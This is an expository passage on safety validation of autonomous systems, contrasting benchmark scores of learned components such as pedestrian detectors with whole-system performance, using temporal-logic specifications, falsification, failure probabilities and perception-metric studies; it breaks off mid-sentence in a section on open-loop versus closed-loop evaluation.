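# Evaluating Whole Autonomous Systems Rather Than Their Learned Components

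## Systems, environments and specifications

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions over time, without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots and software agents built on language models. Most contain at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Developers usually score such a part by itself on a benchmark, a fixed set of examples with known answers. But passengers and pedestrians care about how the whole system behaves when it is running, which is what safety validation examines. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes safety validation as ensuring that a system operates correctly and safely in its environment.

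Regulators also evaluate whole systems. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must support their safety case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Because this standard applies to driving as a whole, an object detector's score cannot show that a system meets it.

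### A car at a crossing

One example is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Its front camera records several images a second. An object detector, here a neural network trained on labelled pictures, marks the people and vehicles in each image. A motion predictor, also learned, estimates where each will be over the next few seconds. A planner uses those estimates to pick a path and speed, and the brakes and steering carry out the plan. In this car the planner is hand-written code, so the detector and predictor are the only learned components.

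The system under test is all of this together, including the software that passes data between the parts, because parts that work well alone can still fail in combination. Stanford AI Lab lists unexpected behaviour from interacting subcomponents among the things that testing can uncover. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) similarly defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software "collectively capable" of the entire driving task, and treats detecting objects, planning manoeuvres and braking as subtasks.

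The environment is everything outside the system that affects it or that it affects, including the pedestrian, the other cars, the road surface, the rain and the low sun. Usage varies. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses "system" to mean the car and the sidewalk combined in an almost identical example. Limiting the term to the car is more convenient for testing, because engineers can change the car but not the street.

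A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses its next action from what it has observed so far. In the car, the detector, predictor and planner together form the policy, which turns a history of camera images into a braking command. A run is one complete episode of the policy acting in the environment, written as a sequence of states. Each state lists whatever matters at that moment, such as the position and speed of the car and of the pedestrian, and how wet the road is.

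A scenario is the starting conditions and outside events that define one test. For example, a pedestrian waits two metres from the kerb, then walks out at a normal pace on a wet road. The European regulation sorts scenarios into three groups. Nominal scenarios cover foreseeable, non-critical traffic. Critical scenarios involve rare conditions or known weaknesses, such as heavy rain or low sun glaring into the cameras. In failure scenarios, a component of the vehicle fails.

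All of these belong to an operational domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Regulators call it the operational design domain. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft UN rules require manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users. Every later number has to be interpreted in light of the domain, since "one failure in a million runs" means little without knowing the conditions of those runs.

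### The feedback loop

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and the camera records ten images a second. With no braking, each image comes from one metre nearer the crossing than the last. If the planner brakes after the first image, the following ones come from further back than they otherwise would, and the pedestrian, noticing that the car has slowed, may decide to step out. The detector's output at one moment therefore helps to determine which images it receives later. In symbols, one step of the loop is

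$$o_t = g(s_t, x_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_1, \ldots, o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = h(s_t, a_t, x_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $o_t$ is the observation (the camera image), $\pi$ is the policy and $a_t$ is the action. The function $g$ describes how the camera forms an image, and $h$ describes how the world changes from one step to the next. The disturbance $x_t$ is something the tester can vary at that step, such as sensor noise, the weather or the pedestrian's next move.

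Corso and colleagues write all this as $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t)$. They omit the action because the system and the environment model stay fixed during a test and only the disturbances vary. If the policy makes random choices, those must also count as disturbances. For a whole run they write $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$, which maps a sequence of disturbances to a sequence of states. A score computed on recorded images leaves out the loop, because the detector's output can't change the next image.

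### Writing down what must not happen

A specification is a precise statement of what must or must not happen during a run. For the car, one candidate is: always, the distance to the pedestrian exceeds one metre. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about how things unfold over time, shortens this to

$$\Box\,(d > 1),$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres and the square means "always". A run satisfies the formula only if the inequality holds at every step. If the distances are 12, 6, 2, 0.8 and 3 metres, the run violates it, even though nobody got hurt and the last reading is fine. Engineers like such formulas because they reduce ambiguity and a computer can check them against thousands of runs. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation, in which two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the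 same time.

Formal wording also makes bad wording easier to catch. A pedestrian who brushes past a parked car comes within a metre of it and so violates $\Box(d > 1)$, through no fault of the car. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, use a rule without this defect: keep a minimum distance from any object while in motion. With $v$ for the car's speed, that becomes $\Box(v > 0 \Rightarrow d > 1)$. Unfortunately a car that never moves satisfies it perfectly. Badithela and colleagues deal with needless stopping directly. Their car must stop just before the crossing point if there is a pedestrian, must not stop there if there is none, and must not stop anywhere earlier on the road. They write the second of these as

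$$\Box\,\big(\text{pedestrian} \;\vee\; \neg(\text{car at the stopping point} \wedge v = 0)\big),$$

or in words: always, either there is a pedestrian, or the car is not standing at the stopping point.

Safety properties are specifications that rule out a bad event, and a single finite run can refute one. Liveness properties require a good event at some point, such as "the car eventually gets past the crossing". They are awkward to test because no finite run can refute them, since the car might still get past the crossing later. Adding a deadline solves the problem, because a run of 100 seconds is enough to refute "the car gets past the crossing within 100 seconds".

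### Why "no collision" belongs to no single part

Say the pedestrian is standing in the road, and the detector first reports them when the car is 15 metres away. Braking at $b$ metres per second squared from speed $v$, the car needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, ignoring any delay before the brakes bite. The outcome then depends on things that the detector has no influence over:

| Speed | Braking | Distance needed | Outcome |
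|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s² (dry road) | 10 m | stops 5 m short |
| 14 m/s | 5 m/s² (dry road) | 19.6 m | collision |
| 10 m/s | 2.5 m/s² (wet road) | 20 m | collision |

The detector did the same thing in all three runs. The brakes are not simply at fault either, since the same brakes were good enough on the same dry road at the lower speed. Both of the bad runs would also end without a collision if the pedestrian stepped back onto the kerb in time. Corso and colleagues illustrate this with the requirement that a test vehicle "shall not collide with pedestrians". This requirement involves both the vehicle and the people around it, so validation has to cover the two together.

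Seshia and colleagues go further and suggest that a formal specification of a learned component may be unnecessary. Such a specification is also very hard to write for, say, a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. A minimum distance is easier to specify and does not refer to any learned component. But when the system violates the distance rule, engineers need further analysis to know whether to retrain the detector or rewrite the planner. Seshia and colleagues accept that testing a component works better when it has its own specification, but they suggest that an approximate one, inferred from the component's behavior, could be enough.

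### Four questions for a tester

Corso and colleagues distinguish three questions a tester can ask about a system $\mathcal{M}$, an environment $\mathcal{E}$ and a safety property $\psi$. In their notation, $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$ means that the disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ produce a run that violates the property, and $p(\mathbf{x})$ is how likely those disturbances are in the real environment.

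The first is whether there is a failure at all. Falsification is the search for one:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

The second is which failure is likeliest:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

The third is how probable failure is, taking all the ways of failing together:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big].$$

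The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the run violates the property and 0 otherwise, so its average over disturbances drawn from $p$ is the failure probability.

A toy version shows how the answers differ. Imagine that only four things can happen at the crossing, with these invented probabilities:

| Scenario | Probability | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody steps out | 0.950 | satisfied |
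| Pedestrian steps out, dry road | 0.040 | satisfied |
| Pedestrian steps out, wet road | 0.008 | violated |
| Pedestrian steps out, wet road, sun in the camera | 0.002 | violated |

Either of the last two rows is a complete answer to the first question. Only the wet road without glare answers the second. The answer to the third is 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.01, or one approach in a hundred, which would be unacceptable for a car.

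Real problems have far more than four rows. A tester who can choose among ten disturbances at each of fifty time steps faces $10^{50}$ possible sequences, which is why so much of the research concerns search algorithms. The questions also require different information. Falsification needs no probabilities, so it may find failures that no car could avoid, such as hitting a pedestrian who leaps out one metre ahead of the bumper. Searching for the most likely failure helps to filter out such cases, but both the most likely failure and $P_{\text{fail}}$ depend on $p(\mathbf{x})$, which has to come from expert judgement or data. When there are thousands of ways to fail, the most likely one may account for a tiny share of the total risk.

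The fourth question is whether failure can be proved impossible. In the same notation, it asks whether

$$f(\mathbf{x}) \in \psi \quad \text{for every possible } \mathbf{x}.$$

In the standard procedure that Seshia and colleagues describe, a verification program takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and reports whether the property holds, typically with a counterexample if it does not. One failed test is enough to show that a system violates the property, but passed tests cannot show that it satisfies the property unless they cover every possibility. Stanford AI Lab lists how confident to be in a system after a search finds no failures as a question that still needs work. A proof does establish that the property holds, but only for the models, so its value depends on how closely they resemble the actual car and street. A proof also requires a workable description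 of the system's internals, whereas a tester can approach the other three questions by running the system as a black box.

Researchers have often treated falsification, failure probability and proof-based methods as separate subjects. *Algorithms for Validation*, a new textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, brings them into a common framework.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. NASA defines verification as showing that a product complies with its requirements, one "shall" statement at a time, and validation as showing that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. A car can pass verification but fail validation. For example, its makers might prove that it meets a requirement to keep a metre away from every pedestrian while moving, but passengers would not want to ride in it if it braked hard for every plastic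 bag that blew across the road. The requirement itself might also be wrong, for instance if its writer forgot about cyclists.

The research literature distinguishes verification from validation less clearly. NASA accepts a test, an inspection or a demonstration as verification, while Corso and colleagues use "formal verification" to mean mathematical proof. Seshia and colleagues also apply "formal verification" to simulations that search for violations of a formal specification with no guarantee of finding them. Corso and colleagues use "validation" for methods that check a stated property, which sounds more like verification. They chose the term because the methods test full-scale prototypes in simulated operating conditions. It is usually more informative to know which of the four questions a method answers than what its inventors called it.

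### Cars, aircraft and software agents

Cars and aircraft are the two major applications in the survey by Corso and colleagues. The aircraft cases include collision avoidance and a camera-guided plane taxiing on the ground. In most of the car and aircraft cases, how close the system came to failure can be measured in metres. The survey also lists a free-floating robot that has to reach a target, a hovercraft in gusting wind, an automatic transmission, a wind turbine and a steam condenser.

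The same distinction between component and system applies to agents built on language models. An agent fixing a bug reads files, edits them and runs the program, and each edit changes what it will read next. The language model is the learned component, but the system under test also includes the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it. A specification might be "never delete a file outside the project folder", which is as easy to check as a distance in metres. Supplying $p(\mathbf{x})$ is much harder, because it would have to cover whatever the agent may receive from users, web pages and other programs.

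## Why a component's score may not predict the system's performance

A benchmark score helps developers compare object detectors. But a team choosing one for the car at the crossing wants to know how the choice changes the chance of hitting a pedestrian, and a detector with a better score does not always make the car safer.

### What the score averages over

A component score summarises how well a learned component's outputs match the labels in a dataset. A detector outputs boxes around objects, and evaluators count a box as correct if it overlaps a labelled box closely enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. According to Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, common pass marks are 0.5 and 0.7. Evaluators then count the correct boxes ($TP$), the boxes that match no real object ($FP$) and the objects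 that no box matches ($FN$):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Suppose the images contain 100 pedestrians and the detector draws 120 boxes, 90 of them correct. Its recall is 0.9 and its precision is 0.75. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.82.

A detector also attaches a confidence to each box. If developers keep boxes with lower confidence, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision covers this whole trade-off, by treating precision $P$ as a function of recall $R$ and taking the area under the curve:

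$$AP = \int_0^1 P(R)\,dR.$$

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of $AP$ over classes of object, such as cars and pedestrians.

In all of these numbers, each labelled object in each image is one item. A pedestrian missed at 8 metres lowers recall exactly as much as one missed at 80 metres, and three misses in a row lower it as much as three misses on different days. The planner and the brakes don't enter the calculation at all, and the images usually come from drives that ended long ago. The argument against relying on the score therefore has four premises:

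1. Errors differ in consequence.
2. Errors cluster in time.
3. Other components absorb or amplify errors.
4. The system's own actions change which inputs the component meets.

If any one of these premises holds, the same car can have different failure probabilities with two detectors of equal recall. The size of the difference depends on the car, so each premise needs its own evidence.

### Errors differ in consequence

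A detector that misses a distant parked car rarely causes a problem, but missing a car that brakes hard just ahead can cause a crash. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) uses this contrast to motivate a metric that scores a detector by how much its errors change a planner's output. The planner is a neural network trained on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 short driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The network takes a map and the objects around the car over the previous two seconds, and computes probabilities for where the car will be at each moment of roughly the next four seconds.

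Philion and colleagues run this planner twice on each scene, once with the true objects $b^*$ and once with the detector's objects $\hat b$. Their metric, called PKL, adds up the differences between the two forecasts of the car's position $y$:

$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\Big(p(y_{t+\Delta} \mid b^*)\;\Big\|\;p(y_{t+\Delta} \mid \hat b)\Big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they are the same. Suppose the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.9 when it receives the true objects, but only 0.1 when a pedestrian is missing from its input. The divergence at that moment is $0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{9} \approx 1.76$. If the missed pedestrian is instead in a car park that the car will not enter, the planner's two distributions are the same and the divergence is zero.

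To test the metric, Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles at a time from the true labels. Deleting near or fast vehicles worsened the PKL score much more than deleting distant or slow ones. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), the benchmark's own metric, which combines mAP with several measures of accuracy, hardly changed. They also showed crowd workers pairs of artificially corrupted detections on which the two metrics disagreed, and asked which was more dangerous. Across 75 scenes and 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time. Some of their comments suggested that they misunderstood the task, and nobody measured whether a car drove worse.

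Later in 2020, Guo, Caesar and colleagues, including two of PKL's three inventors, rescored every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge with PKL in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*. Across all entries, PKL and mAP ranked detectors very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Among entries with mAP above 0.45, the correlation was only 0.47. Some of that drop is expected, because correlations tend to shrink when the range of scores narrows. The weaker correlation still matters to developers, who normally choose among the good detectors.

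Driving conditions also affected the two metrics differently. At night, the mAP of one laser-based detector fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but its PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30 (lower is better). Guo and colleagues suggested that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects, especially pedestrians. For another detector, mAP rose from 0.48 in scenes with up to 10 objects to 0.67 in scenes with 60 to 70, while PKL worsened from 0.12 to 1.26. These results show that the choice of metric can change which detector ranks higher, but they don't establish which metric is the better guide to safety.

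More recently, Gamerdinger and colleagues built a safety score by hand instead of learning it from a planner. They weight each object by how soon it could collide with the car and how badly the collision would injure someone, and the worst missed object counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one. In one scene, the detector never reports another car approaching from the left. The object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as that car gets nearer, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

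Over 4,995 frames from 159 accident scenarios, mean F1 for objects was 0.974 and the mean combined safety score was 0.552. That gap exaggerates the problem with object detection, because the combined score also includes errors in finding the lane. The safety score for objects alone averaged 0.697. Gamerdinger and colleagues also used a statistical imitation of a detector, and they compared formulas without letting a car drive on the detections. They found that the safety scores agreed with the ordinary ones in most scenarios. The first premise is surely true, but these studies don't show how often it changes the outcome of a drive.

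### Errors cluster in time

Suppose two detectors each miss a pedestrian in 10% of frames, so both have a recall of 0.9. The car takes three images during its approach and brakes unless the detector misses the pedestrian in all three.

Detector A misses a pedestrian in any given image with probability 0.1, independently of the other images. The car fails after three misses in a row, which have probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$. Detector B either recognises a pedestrian in every image or misses them in every image, perhaps because a dark coat blends into the background. It misses one pedestrian in ten throughout the approach, so the car fails with probability 0.1. The two detectors have the same recall, but the car with detector B fails a hundred times as often.

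Real detectors lie somewhere in between. If $r$ is the chance that a miss follows a miss, and the overall miss rate stays at 0.1, the failure chance is $0.1 \times r^2$:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Recall | Failure chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| 1 (fully persistent) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A detector with higher recall can even fail in more approaches. A detector with a recall of 0.8 and independent misses fails in 0.8% of approaches, while one with a recall of 0.95 and fully persistent misses fails in 5%.

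A detector's errors are likely to persist from one image to the next, because consecutive images of the same person are very similar and a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Tracking programs link detections over time and estimate whether each object is still there. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argued that detections at nearby moments are highly correlated, and criticised tracking programs for assuming otherwise.

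In one of their examples, from the KITTI driving dataset, a laser-based detector lost a vehicle for three frames and then found it again. Before the gap, the tracker was 99.9% sure that the vehicle existed. If misses are independent with a probability of 0.05, three in a row are so unlikely that the estimate drops to

$$\frac{0.05^3 \times 0.999}{0.05^3 \times 0.999 + 0.001} \approx 0.11.$$

The tracker comes close to treating the vehicle as gone. Motro and Ghosh added a hidden yes-or-no variable for whether an object is currently detectable, which tends to keep its value from one frame to the next. With that change, the estimate after the gap was 0.875. Modelling this persistence notably improved tracking with all three detectors they tried.

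Not all misses persist, however. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, studied objects that a detector misses in only a few frames of a video. Leaving aside obvious causes such as motion blur, they traced most of these misses to the fixed grid of candidate boxes that many detectors of the time used. An object near the boundary between two candidates could briefly match neither. A car that needs only one detection out of several could usually tolerate such errors. Recall ignores the order of the frames, so a tester needs the ordered frames to distinguish brief misses from persistent ones.

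### Other components absorb or amplify errors

So far the car has braked on a single detection, which makes it vulnerable to false alarms. Engineers therefore often require several detections in a row before the planner reacts. Suppose the car brakes only if the detector reports the pedestrian in all three images. Detector A, whose misses are independent, now fails with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$, while Detector B still fails with probability 0.1. The new braking rule makes B the better choice, though A was better under the old rule and neither detector has changed.

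Planners can also make some errors harmless. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, analysed planners that choose the action with the highest expected utility, a number that encodes how good or bad each outcome is. Let $p(s)$ be the true distribution over states of the world, $q(s)$ the distribution that perception reports, and $U(s,a)$ the utility of action $a$ in state $s$. The error changes the planner's preference for action $a^*$ over action $a$ by

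$$\int \big(q(s) - p(s)\big)\,\big(U(s,a^*) - U(s,a)\big)\,ds.$$

The part of the error that contributes to this integral is planning-critical, and the rest, which leaves the choice unchanged, is planning-invariant.

In their example, a car two metres wide drives along the middle of a road with a traffic cone on it. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, braking hard −5, and driving past 0. The cone is actually two to three metres left of centre, so the car should drive on. Perception places it between zero and one metre left of centre, so driving on appears to have a utility of −10 and the car brakes hard unnecessarily. If perception had instead placed the cone two to three metres right of centre, the position error would have been larger, about five metres instead of two, but the car would have correctly driven on.

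Li and Yang criticised PKL on similar grounds. A falsely detected cone might cause a wide detour that adds only a little time, while another error causes a slight swerve into a real cone. PKL measures the change in behaviour, which is larger for the harmless detour. Their own metric is calculated from the planner's utility function, so it can't be used with the many newer planners that have none and instead learn to map inputs directly to driving behaviour. Any mistake in that function also affects the metric.

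### The system's actions change its inputs

At half its usual speed, the car at the crossing gets two images per metre instead of one, so it has twice as many chances to detect the pedestrian before the car reaches any given point. A cautious planner therefore gives the same detector more images and changes the mix of distances and viewing angles in them. A lane change or a late turn also changes that mix.

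A benchmark average is valid for the mixture of images in the benchmark. Using it to predict performance on the road means assuming that the car will meet a similar mixture. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), which computes the behaviour of a camera-guided system from a table of its perception errors, explicitly makes this assumption, treating the distribution of inputs to the network as fixed over time. The assumption may be close enough for a small change to a planner. But a planner that follows other cars more closely, for example, gives the detector many more images of partly hidden pedestrians.

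### Sixteen detectors in one simulated car

The four premises show that component scores can mislead. Measuring how much they mislead in practice requires testing different detectors in the same car as it drives. Schreier, Renz and colleagues did this in the CARLA driving simulator in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), which they described as the first measurement of how well different detection metrics predict driving performance.

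Schreier and colleagues trained eight kinds of laser-based detector and saved each after 36 and 72 hours, which made 16 detectors. They tested each one on the same 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic, with the same tracker, neural planner and steering controller. The simulator, CARLA, supplied the lane and the state of the traffic lights, so detection was the main source of error. They then compared each detector's scores with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines how much of the route the car completed with its collisions and traffic violations.

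| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement of the plan | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final displacement of the plan | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The values are sizes of correlation, without their signs. All are high, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that component scores are useless. NDS did best on both outcomes. It is defined as

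$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\text{mAP} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(1 - \min(1, e_k)\big)\Big],$$

where the $e_k$ are average errors in properties such as position, size, heading and speed, measured on the objects that the detector did find. NDS also counts a detection as correct by the distance between the centres of the boxes instead of by their overlap. When Schreier and colleagues removed all the error terms, the correlation with driving score was still 0.82, so the different matching rule seems to account for part of the advantage.

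The advantage is small. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.85 from 16 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.95, and these points come in pairs that share a design. NDS and average precision predict collisions about equally well. It's safer to conclude that both metrics predicted driving performance well here than that one of them is the right metric.

The two displacement metrics are planner-based and measure how far the planned path moves when the planner receives the detector's objects instead of the true ones. Both were clearly worse at predicting collisions, and Schreier and colleagues warned against relying on such metrics alone. They did not test PKL, so their warning is not conclusive evidence against it, but it is consistent with Li and Yang's objection that the size of a change in plan is a poor measure of how bad the change is.

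Weighting average precision by closeness to the car raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955, the best reported for any metric, but lowered its correlation with driving score. Schreier and colleagues explained that this weighting favours defensive driving, in which the car completes less of its route. The better metric therefore depends on whether the specification covers only avoiding collisions or also completing the route.

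Three features of the design probably made the scores look more predictive than they would be elsewhere. First, half of the detectors had only half the training, which widened the range of quality, whereas Guo and colleagues saw rankings diverge among similar detectors. Second, every detector worked with the same planner. Third, the tracker filtered out any object it had not followed for four consecutive frames. Different errors might matter with another planner or filter, and Schreier and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the planner.

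Third, Schreier and colleagues calculated the component scores from logs of the same drives that produced the driving scores, so they scored each detector on the images its own car had encountered. This removes the mismatch described in the fourth premise. A developer who scores detectors on a fixed benchmark still has that mismatch.

### From a confusion matrix to a system specification

Correlations describe a group of detectors. For one detector in one car, researchers can sometimes calculate the system's performance from its errors. Badithela and colleagues did this in 2021 for a car that must stop at a crossing only for a pedestrian.

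They start with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector gives each label for each true situation. Theirs is an invented one:

| Detector's label | Truly a pedestrian | Truly another object | Truly empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

Each column adds up to 1. Recall for pedestrians is the top left entry, about 0.67.

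The controller treats every label as true. The road has 65 cells, with the crossing next to cell 57, so the car has to stop in cell 56. Its speed is the number of cells it covers per step, and it can change by at most one at a time. If the label is "pedestrian", the controller brakes to stop in cell 56. If the label is "other object", it slows to a speed of 1 and keeps going. If the label is "empty", it speeds up to the maximum.

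Badithela and colleagues then combine the two into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. For each state $s$, they find which labels $y$ would make the controller move the car to state $s'$, and add up the probabilities of those labels given the true situation $e$:

$$\Pr(s, s') = \sum_{y \,:\, K(s,y) = s'} C(y, e).$$

Here $K$ is the controller and $C$ is the confusion matrix. When a pedestrian is present and the car's speed is 10, the controller reduces the speed to 9 if the pedestrian is classified as either "pedestrian" or "other object", so that transition has probability 10/15 + 2/15 = 12/15.

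The probability of a run is the product of its transition probabilities. The probability of meeting the specification is the sum of the probabilities of all runs that satisfy it. A program called a probabilistic model checker can compute this sum even for very large chains.

One case is simple enough to do by hand. A car that starts in the first cell at a speed of 10, its maximum, must slow down at every single step, because $10 + 9 + \cdots + 1 = 55$ cells is exactly the distance to cell 56. In the first nine steps either "pedestrian" or "other object" will do. In the last step only "pedestrian" makes the car stop. The probability of success is

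$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.0895.$$

(The paper prints 0.895, which misplaces the decimal point.) A car whose detector is right about pedestrians two thirds of the time therefore stops correctly less than a tenth of the time. With the same detector, the car does better at lower starting speeds because it has time to recover from a wrong label. Mistaking the pedestrian for another object does no harm until the final step.

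The calculation shows why raising recall isn't always an improvement. A detector tuned for higher recall but lower precision makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop at an empty crossing, which the specification forbids. Badithela and colleagues concluded that maximising either measure alone cannot satisfy all the requirements.

#### What the calculation assumes about frames

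Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the detector draws each label independently from the same column of the confusion matrix, as detector A does. Suppose instead that a detector with the same confusion matrix picks one label at the start and repeats it for the entire approach. The car stops correctly if that label is "pedestrian" and fails otherwise. The probability of picking "pedestrian" is 10/15, so the chance of success is now about 0.67 instead of 0.09.

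Persistence helps this car because it needs ten good labels in a row, but it harmed the car that needed only one good label out of three. So the independence assumption can make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and an engineer cannot tell which from the confusion matrix. One repair is to measure how often each label follows each other label, and to add the previous label, or a hidden variable like that of Motro and Ghosh, to the state of the Markov chain. This requires labelled video in its original order and makes the chain larger.

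#### Real detections and later refinements

Two years later, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, applied the method to YOLOv3, by then an old detector, on 85 nuScenes scenes. They changed the confusion matrix in two ways. First, they built a separate matrix for each ten-metre band of distance, so that the chain uses the error rates for the car's current distance. Second, they replaced individual objects with the facts the planner needs. If the car will stop for a group of pedestrians either way, it doesn't matter whether the detector finds all of them or just one.

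At low speeds, splitting the confusion matrix by distance roughly doubled the computed probability of meeting the specification, but only to around 20%, even with a maximum speed of 1. Within ten metres, the detector had found only 31 of 152 labelled pedestrians. It had been trained on a different dataset and used a single camera, and the model had no tracker to follow objects between frames. Badithela and colleagues left tracking to future work and assumed a stationary pedestrian. In a separate test with random confusion matrices, the probability came close to 100% once the detector recognised more than 99% of pedestrians.

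*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two further problems with error rates. Rates estimated from limited data are uncertain, and a detector's accuracy varies within a single distance band. Verification that uses one rate for each band can therefore pass a system that should fail. Cleaveland and colleagues replaced each rate with an interval and proved that, with high probability, the resulting model does not overstate safety. In tests on automatic emergency braking, including with the newer detector YOLO11 in CARLA, their safety estimates erred on the cautious side where those of simpler methods did not. Weather and lighting need similar treatment. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate perception model for each environment condition, as part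 of a proof assembled from smaller proofs.

### When a component score is enough

Component tests are faster than whole-system tests. In the 16-detector study, component scores took about four minutes per detector to compute, while driving the routes took three days on one graphics processor. This comparison slightly favors component tests because their logs came from the three-day drives, but a team with suitable recordings can reuse them for every new detector. Tests on recordings are also repeatable, whereas no two drives on a real road are the same.

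Component scores also help to locate faults. After a collision, engineers can score the detector on the images from that run to see whether it missed the pedestrian. A detection team can also work without waiting for the rest of the car, if it knows which errors matter. In the 2023 method of Badithela and colleagues, the specification and the planner determine only the choice of metric, and engineers can still build and test the detector by itself. The choice of metric also matters when scoring whole planners. Across eight planners, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between one score on recorded data and closed-loop driving, but no significant correlation for the traditional position error.

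A component score can set an upper limit on the system's failure rate, even if the component's errors aren't independent. The car that brakes on any of three detections can fail only if the detector misses all three images, so its chance of failure is at most the miss rate for any one of them. For the car that needs all three detections, the chance is at most the sum of the three miss rates. If each miss rate is 0.01%, the first car fails in at most 0.01% of approaches and the second in at most 0.03%.

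These limits hold only if the miss rates are measured at the distances and speeds and in the weather in which the car will approach pedestrians, and if the rest of the car works. To show that the car with three chances fails at most once in a million approaches, an engineer needs a recall of 99% if the misses can be assumed independent, since $0.01^3$ is one in a million. Without that assumption, the engineer needs a recall of 99.9999%, which would require millions of labelled pedestrians to measure.

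## Open-loop scores and closed-loop performance

Some driving systems consist of one neural network that turns camera images directly into a planned path. These systems have no separate detector to score, but a test of the whole network can still leave out feedback. In an open-loop evaluation, the network receives recorded images, and the tester compares each plan with what the human driver did. The next image comes from the recording, whatever the network planned. In a closed-loop evaluation, a car or a simulator carries out the plan, and the next image comes from wherever the car ends up.

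The usual open-loop score is displacement error, the average distance between the planned positions $\hat y_t$ and the human's recorded positions $y_t$ over the next few seconds:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t - y_t \rVert.$$

It is cheap and repeatable, and it uses real images and real traffic, which simulators still imitate imperfectly.

### What a recording leaves out

A planner that always points the car one degree to the left of the lane would have an error of one degree in every frame of an open-loop test, because each recorded image comes from the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test at 10 metres per second, the car would drift 17 centimetres further left every second. With 90 centimetres to spare on each side, it would leave the lane after about five seconds. A second planner might always be wrong by two degrees, switching between left and right ten times a second.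 Its open-loop error would be twice as large, but the car would stay within four centimetres of its line.

Errors can also breed further errors, because a planner that has learned from human driving has seen few images from a car that is off course. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is on the human's path, and in the worst case makes one at every step after the first. Over $T$ steps, an open-loop test finds $\varepsilon T$ mistakes on average. In closed loop the expected number can be as high as

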